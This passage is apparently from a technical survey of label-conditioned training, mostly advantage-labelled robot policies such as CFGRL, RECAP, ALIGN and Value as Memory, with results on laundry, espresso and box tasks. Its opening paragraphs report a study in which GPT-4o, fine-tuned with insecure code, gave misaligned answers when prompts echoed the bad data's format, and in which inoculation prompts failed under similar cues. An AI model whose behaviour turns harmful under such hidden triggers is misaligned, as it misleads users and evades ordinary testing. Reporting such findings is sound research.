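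After training on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary test questions. This rose to 22.3% when the prompt also asked for the answer in a format that resembled code. The format of the bad examples acted as a label, although nobody had labelled them.

They also tested *inoculation prompting*, which resembles deliberate marking. It gives each bad training example an instruction that makes the behaviour acceptable, such as a statement that cheating is allowed. The model should then connect the behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. This worked on ordinary test questions, but the bad behaviour returned when the prompt contained the instruction or harmless instructions of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning.

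Dubiński and colleagues still consider these methods potentially useful, since they often eliminate bad behaviour in ordinary use and make it less frequent even when a cue is present. The cues still had an effect, though a weaker one, when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning. They did not test markers added throughout pretraining, which may create a cleaner separation than a sentence added later. Developers who mark bad examples need to test the model with prompts that resemble those examples, because ordinary questions can miss the problem.

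## 2025–2026: labelling actions as better or worse than usual

Robotics has a close counterpart to the "good" and "bad" markers that researchers put into pretraining text. Since 2025, several groups have marked each logged action according to its advantage, which is how much better or worse it is than usual in that situation. The policy trains on all the actions with their marks, and after training the user always asks for a good action. Kumar and colleagues had already conditioned on advantages in 2019, but only in simulation. Some of the newer policies run on physical robots that fold laundry and make coffee.

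### What an advantage label changes

A return label depends on everything that happens after a step. If a robot drops a shirt, picks it up and folds it, a policy conditioned on success learns to imitate the drop along with the folding. An advantage label can mark the drop as bad and the recovery as good.

The difference is large even for a single decision. In the left/right example, going left succeeds 10% of the time and going right 80%, and the average success rate in the log is 24%. Subtracting that average gives advantages of −0.14 for left and +0.56 for right. A policy conditioned on success still goes left a third of the time, while one conditioned on a positive advantage always goes right.

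The user also no longer has to guess which return to request. In any state, the advantages average to zero under the logged behaviour, so at least one logged action has an advantage of zero or more.

Luck also matters less, provided that the advantages are accurate. In the earlier choice between a 1% chance of 100 and a certain 10, a policy asked for 100 always gambles. The log's average return is 5.5, so the gamble has an advantage of −4.5 and the safe action has an advantage of +4.5. A policy asked for a positive advantage therefore always chooses the safe action. But the advantage has to be an average over many attempts. If the program subtracts 5.5 from the result of one winning gamble, that gamble looks 94.5 better than usual.

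Advantage labels do not automatically join trajectories. For the delivery robot at the street door, walking to the hall is the first step of the best route. But it is worth about 3.7 under the logged behaviour, compared with an average of 4.1, so the label marks it as worse than usual. Labels also cannot help with actions that never occur in the log. Computing them usually requires a value function, which Emmons and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

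### Why favouring better actions improves the policy

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, prove a general result about this kind of reweighting. Their method, CFGRL, aims for the policy

π(a | s) ∝ β(a | s) · f(A(s, a))

where A is the advantage under the behaviour policy β. The function f must be bounded, must never be negative and must never fall as the advantage rises. The theorem states that π then has an expected return at least as high as that of β.

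The proof starts with two actions, x and y, drawn from β in the same state. If x has the higher Q-value, it also has the higher advantage, so f is at least as large for x as for y. The differences in Q and in f therefore never have opposite signs:

(Q(x) − Q(y)) · (f(x) − f(y)) ≥ 0

Multiplying this out and averaging over all pairs shows that the mean of Q·f is at least the mean of Q times the mean of f. Dividing by the mean of f turns the left-hand side into the average Q-value under the new policy, which is therefore at least V(s). By a standard theorem, if this holds in every state, the new policy's total return is at least as high as β's.

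Many choices of f qualify. It can be 1 for actions with an advantage of zero or more and 0 for the rest, which corresponds to a good/bad label, or an exponential, as in advantage-weighted regression. It can also be the probability that the action leads to success or to a chosen goal, because that probability is a Q-value. Eysenbach and colleagues proved this last case in 2022 with essentially the same inequality.

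### Guidance strengthens the label after training

Raising f to a power w, with w at least 0, gives another function that satisfies the conditions:

π(a | s) ∝ β(a | s) · f(A(s, a))^w

At w = 0 the policy is β, and at w = 1 it is the ordinary conditioned policy. Here is the left/right example again, with the probability of success as f:

| w | Goes right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 24% |
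| 1 | 67% | 57% |
| 2 | 94% | 76% |
| 3 | 99% | 79% |

At w = 2 the weights are 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.128 for right and 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 for left, so right gets 94% of the total. A second round of data collection would produce the same policy, but changing w requires no new attempts.

With only two actions, a program can calculate these powers directly. A robot arm has a continuous range of movements, so CFGRL uses *flow matching*, a method closely related to the diffusion models that generate images. The network learns to turn random noise into a plausible action. In training, the program mixes a logged action with noise in a random proportion, and the network predicts the direction from the noise to the action. The network also receives the state and a label marking the action as good or bad. The program leaves the label blank 10% of the time, so one network learns both the labelled policy and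 the unlabelled one.

To choose an action, the program starts from noise and takes 16 small steps, each in the direction

v = v(blank) + w · (v(good) − v(blank))

This is called *guidance*. If the unlabelled prediction would turn the wrist 2 degrees and the labelled prediction would turn it 5, the wrist turns 5 degrees with w = 1 and 8 degrees with w = 2, which is further than either prediction.

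The rule comes from Bayes' formula. The ratio of the labelled policy to the unlabelled one is proportional to the probability that an action counts as good, which serves as f. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference and the power w into a multiplier. Eysenbach and colleagues used the same ratio in 2022 to remove the effect of averaging over goals.

Advantage-weighted regression aims for a similar policy by giving good examples more weight in training. The strength of this weighting is fixed once training starts, so trying another value means training again, whereas guidance lets the user change w afterwards. Frans and colleagues point out that the weights also make a few examples dominate each update, while guidance trains on all examples equally.

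### Results on fixed logs

Frans and colleagues trained one value function for each task and used it with several methods for turning values into a policy. The table shows average success rates in per cent. Robomimic is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations. Flow Q-learning trains its policy to raise the learned Q-value directly while staying close to the logged actions.

| Tasks | Advantage-weighted regression, diffusion policy | Flow Q-learning | CFGRL |
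|---|---|---|---|
| OGBench (9 tasks) | 27.8 | 27.1 | 36.8 |
| Robomimic (8 tasks) | 45.6 | 38.0 | 56.3 |

CFGRL led or tied on 13 of the 17 tasks, but its results varied greatly between training runs. In one maze it averaged 75% with a standard deviation of 43 points, while both of the other methods averaged 98%. The researchers tuned the strength of every method separately for each task, and they did not include plain cloning in the comparison. CFGRL reached 50% on a task of fitting a square nut, using logs from skilled operators. Bhargava and colleagues reported 79% for cloning on what appears to be the same task.

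These experiments used the simple good/bad label with a threshold of zero. In theory, w should then make no difference, since 0 and 1 raised to any positive power remain 0 and 1, but varying w still improved performance. One possible reason, which the theorem does not cover, is that an imperfect network gives some bad actions too much probability even when conditioned on the "good" label, and stronger guidance reduces that probability.

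The method can also work without a value function. For goal-conditioned cloning, f is the probability of reaching the goal, so the program needs only the network's predictions with and without the goal. Ordinary goal-conditioned cloning corresponds to w = 1. Frans and colleagues compared it with w = 3, using the same setting for every task:

| OGBench tasks | Goal-conditioned cloning, w = 1 | With guidance, w = 3 |
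|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks without images | 19.4 | 24.4 |
| The same 17 tasks, with intermediate goals | 27.9 | 40.6 |
| 7 tasks with images | 10.0 | 16.9 |

In the second row, one policy chooses intermediate goals and another pursues them, with guidance applied to both. The gain was largest on hard mazes. In one, a simulated humanoid's success rate rose from 23% to 64%. With guidance, the single policy's success rate on the largest point maze rose from 4% to 30%, but success on the hardest puzzles stayed at zero. The goals specified only the relevant variables, such as the robot's position, so they were not overly strict, a problem that had held cloning back on this benchmark.

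The guarantee for goals covers only improvement over a policy that ignores the goal, so it does not rule out the losses from averaging that Eysenbach and colleagues found.

### When more guidance hurts

In Frans and colleagues' tests, success rates generally rose with w but sometimes fell once w passed a certain point, probably because the policy moved too far from the logged behaviour.

This can happen even with perfect models. The theorem guarantees that every w gives at least the return of β, but not that w = 3 is better than w = 1. For the delivery robot at the street door, with f(A) = e^A, the logged behaviour earns 4.1 on average. With w = 1, the robot goes to the hall about a third of the time and almost always continues to the office, so it averages 6.4. With w = 3, it goes to the hall only 4% of the time and averages 5.1. More guidance makes the robot follow the values more closely,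 but those values are calculated as if it will usually choose the kitchen once it reaches the hall.

The sampling procedure adds its own errors. *Embodiment-Classifier Guidance* (2026), which uses guidance to transfer a robot policy to different robot arms, notes that sampling with a guidance weight other than 1 does not reproduce the intended distribution exactly, because the guided directions at intermediate noise levels do not correspond to a noisy version of that distribution. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) summarises an analysis by Chidambaram and colleagues of simple one-dimensional cases, which found that samples gather at the edges of the labelled distribution as guidance grows, and that a small error in the network can push them well outside it. For a robot, an action at the edge could be an unusually fast or forceful movement.

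### RECAP: telling a robot that its advantage is positive

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied these ideas to physical robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs motor commands. Their training method, RECAP, has six steps:

1. **Record the outcome.** A person marks each episode as a success or a failure. Every step costs 1, and a failure costs a large extra amount.
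2. **Train a value function.** A smaller network learns to predict the return from the images and the instruction. For a successful episode, this is minus the number of steps left.
3. **Calculate advantages.** The program compares the predicted time to completion now with the prediction 50 steps later.
4. **Apply a threshold.** Actions above a threshold for the task count as positive and the rest as negative.
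5. **Train the policy.** The model receives the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input and learns to predict the logged actions.
6. **Collect new data.** The robot runs with "Advantage: positive", sometimes with a person ready to take over. The new episodes join the old ones, and the process repeats.

Suppose the value function predicts 400 steps to completion and, 50 steps later, 320. The prediction fell by 80 over 50 steps, so the advantage is +30. If the second prediction is 380, the advantage is −30.

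The value function is fitted to the returns that followed in the data, without Bellman backups. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function could be better in principle, but found this estimate simple and highly reliable. Some luck still affects the advantage, because it is calculated from what happened over those particular 50 steps. If a crumpled shirt falls open by chance, the preceding movement may get a positive label.

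The short interval lets the method join trajectories over several rounds. Once the delivery robot learns to go from the hall to the office, new trips from the lift raise the hall's estimated value towards 10. The door-to-hall part of an old trip can then get a positive label, even if that trip ended in the kitchen. A label based on the trip's full return would not change this way.

The threshold determines what share of the data is labelled positive. This was about 30% of the demonstration data in pretraining and, for most tasks, about 40% of the newly collected data. For folding T-shirts and shorts, the robot already succeeded but was slow, so the researchers labelled only the top 10% as positive. They preferred adjusting the threshold to using strong guidance, which had caused overly aggressive movements. By default they evaluated the policy without extra guidance (w = 1), and they recommend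 w between 1.5 and 2.5 where guidance is useful.

Human corrections always count as positive, whatever the value function predicts. This assumes that the person always makes a good correction, which Amin and colleagues admit is not guaranteed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and they improve finer details such as speed by learning from the robot's own attempts.

### Laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes

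The main measure was *throughput*, the number of successful attempts per hour, which combines speed and reliability. Each attempt had a time limit of 200 seconds for folding a T-shirt or shorts, 500 for folding a button-up shirt, 200 for making a double espresso and 600 for building, labelling and stacking a box.

Throughput on the button-up shirts and the espresso more than doubled, and the failure rate roughly halved, compared with the model before any new data collection. The final success rate was above 90% on most tasks, with the button-up shirts the main exception. Almost all attempts on the T-shirts and shorts succeeded before data collection, so the improvement there was mostly in speed. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

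Throughput on the T-shirts and shorts rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts each. On the boxes, throughput fell after the first round, then reached twice its starting level after the second. Each round on the boxes added 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections.

Amin and colleagues also trained the robot to stop making one specific mistake, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. Two rounds raised its success rate to 97%. According to the main text, this gain came from reinforcement learning alone, without corrections. But an appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is uncertain how well the labels would have worked without human help.

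The researchers compared RECAP with advantage-weighted regression and a version of PPO, using the same robot data on the T-shirts and shorts task. Both alternatives had much lower throughput and had difficulty improving on the model from before data collection. The policy trained with advantage-weighted regression succeeded reasonably often but moved more slowly. PPO normally learns from fresh data, and it was stable here only when each update kept the policy very close to the previous one.

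This comparison favours RECAP because its starting model had already learned to use advantage labels during pretraining, while the other two methods started from a model pretrained without them. However, the other two methods were trained on data collected by running RECAP, which was probably better than the data they would have produced. The tests did not include filtered cloning, which had matched return conditioning in several earlier studies.

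*Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a robotics competition, combines weighting and conditioning by training more often on high-advantage actions and giving the policy an advantage label. It explains that both techniques only shift probability towards good actions that the policy already produces. They work well for making a first attempt cleaner but are less useful for teaching the robot to recover from a failure.

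### How much came from the fixed log

π∗0.6 learned from fixed logs in two stages before it collected any new data. Pretraining used tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations with advantage labels. Fine-tuning then used demonstrations of the chosen task, all marked positive. Amin and colleagues report that this model outperformed one pretrained on demonstrations without labels. Labels therefore helped on a fixed log, but most of the reported improvement on the hardest tasks came after the robot collected new episodes.

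Besides enlarging the log, the new episodes showed the mistakes that this particular policy makes, and many included corrections by a person. No experiment trained a policy to imitate the same episodes without labels or weights, so the results do not separate the benefit of the labels from that of the extra data. The comparison with advantage-weighted regression suggests that how the data is used matters, but it covered only the easiest task.

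### Mixed results from a one-round version

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used RECAP as a comparison method on five tasks. The researchers started from a policy trained on demonstrations and corrections, collected more data with several robots, and ran one round. They tested the policy 120 times per task on two robots that had contributed no training data. The figures are success rates in per cent.

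| Task | Starting policy | After one round of RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 85.8 | 91.7 |
| Charging a phone | 60.0 | 82.5 |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7 | 85.0 |
| Packing a phone | 79.2 | 75.0 |

The average rose from 81.0% to 85.8%, though two tasks got slightly worse. Only the gain on the phone-charging task is clearly larger than chance would explain.

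This was not an exact replication of RECAP, because the starting policy had never trained with advantage labels, each task had its own small value function, and special tokens replaced the written labels. One round of data collection may also be too few, as it was for Physical Intelligence's box task. The results suggest that RECAP's gains depend on its pretraining, its value function, its repeated data collection, or some combination of these.

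*RePO-VLA* (2026) also worked from a reconstruction. No official code or trained model for RECAP was available when the paper was submitted, so its researchers used an open-source reproduction and tested only the part that learns from a fixed log. They point out that a competent policy seldom fails badly while collecting data, so its log contains few examples of recovering from serious failures. Their method deliberately causes difficult situations and records how people correct them. They consider the two sets of results complementary and do not claim that either method is better overall.

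### When labels are wrong or the policy ignores them

Good/bad labels can fail because the program labels actions wrongly or because the policy learns to produce almost the same action regardless of the label. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested remedies for both problems in *ALIGN*, using fixed logs. One robot had to stack three bowls and another had to hang a key on a hook. Each log contained 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 in which the operator deliberately failed and retried before succeeding.

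A method like RECAP's predicts progress at two moments, subtracts one prediction from the other and applies a threshold. Errors in the two predictions can add up, and a small error near the threshold reverses the label. ALIGN instead trains a classifier on pairs of images from ordinary demonstrations, counting a pair as positive if the second image comes more than 30 frames after the first. To label the log, the classifier compares images 50 frames apart. The label is positive during smooth progress, because the second image looks much further along, and negative during a retry, because the scene may look the same or even less complete.

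On separate recordings labelled by people, the RECAP-style method recognised 71.1% of the useful bowl-stacking frames and ALIGN recognised 79.2%. For the key, the figures were 85.8% and 89.1%. When either method marked a frame as useful, it was right more than 90% of the time. The label measures visible progress, which is not quite the same as advantage, so an action that makes the next step easier without changing the scene much could get a negative label.

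ALIGN feeds the label into every layer of the network that generates movements, where the label scales and shifts the signals, to make the policy use it. A written label such as "Advantage: positive" first has to pass through the language part of the model. Wang and colleagues measured the label's effect by changing it while keeping the images and random noise fixed, then checking whether the predicted movement changed consistently. Written labels had a weak effect, and ALIGN's method had the strongest effect of those tested. This is consistent with what Srivastava and colleagues found with commands in 2019.

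The table shows success rates in per cent over 30 attempts for each policy:

| Training | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, ordinary demonstrations only | 46.7 | 6.7 |
| Cloning, all demonstrations | 50.0 | 3.3 |
| RECAP-style labels, written | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| ALIGN's labels, written | 70.0 | 40.0 |
| ALIGN's labels, in every layer | 90.0 | 56.7 |

The RECAP-style labels barely helped on the bowls but helped substantially on the key. The best earlier labelling method in the comparison scored 56.7% on the bowls and 33.3% on the key. ALIGN did much better than cloning the same demonstrations, which is strong evidence that labels can make a mixed log more useful without new data. How much each part contributes is less certain. The last change added six successes out of 30 on the bowls and five on the key, and Wang and colleagues say the results do not establish that each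 part helps independently. They also did not test a policy that imitates only the frames marked positive.

Labelling the frames in more detail, as forward, neutral or backward, lowered the success rate from 90.0% to 86.7% on the bowls and from 56.7% to 33.3% on the key. ALIGN also needs a classifier trained for each task, so it is not yet a general way to label a large log of different tasks.

### Keeping the values up to date

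A value function can become outdated as the policy improves. *Value as Memory* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) updates both repeatedly while the robot works. It still trains the policy with good/bad advantage labels, but it learns values with Bellman backups instead of relying only on complete returns. It also gives the policy recent value estimates as an extra input.

This input helps when similar camera images call for different actions. If a box flap looks almost the same before and after it locks, a rising estimate suggests that the robot should continue, while a flat or falling one suggests that it should try again.

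Yu and colleagues compared the method with RECAP on three tasks. The table gives each policy's success rate in per cent, averaged over its last three versions.

| Method | Building a box | Folding laundry | Assembling a magnetic bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value as Memory | 96.7 | 88.9 | 76.7 |
| Without recent values as input | 81.7 | 48.9 | 43.3 |
| RECAP | 71.7 | 64.4 | 43.3 |

When the policy didn't receive its recent values as input, the method averaged 58.0%, about the same as RECAP's 59.8%. Most of the method's advantage over RECAP therefore seems to come from this input, although some scores varied widely between versions. The values also have to match the current policy. When the researchers kept the final policy but replaced its value function with one trained only on demonstrations, the average fell from 87.4% to 63.7%.

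In a separate comparison, two copies of the same model got equal amounts of new data and training. One copy alternated between long periods of data collection and training, while the other updated its policy eight times as often. The second copy's success rate was 32.8 percentage points higher on average. Both trained on logged actions with advantage labels, but the second collected much more of its data with recently improved policies.
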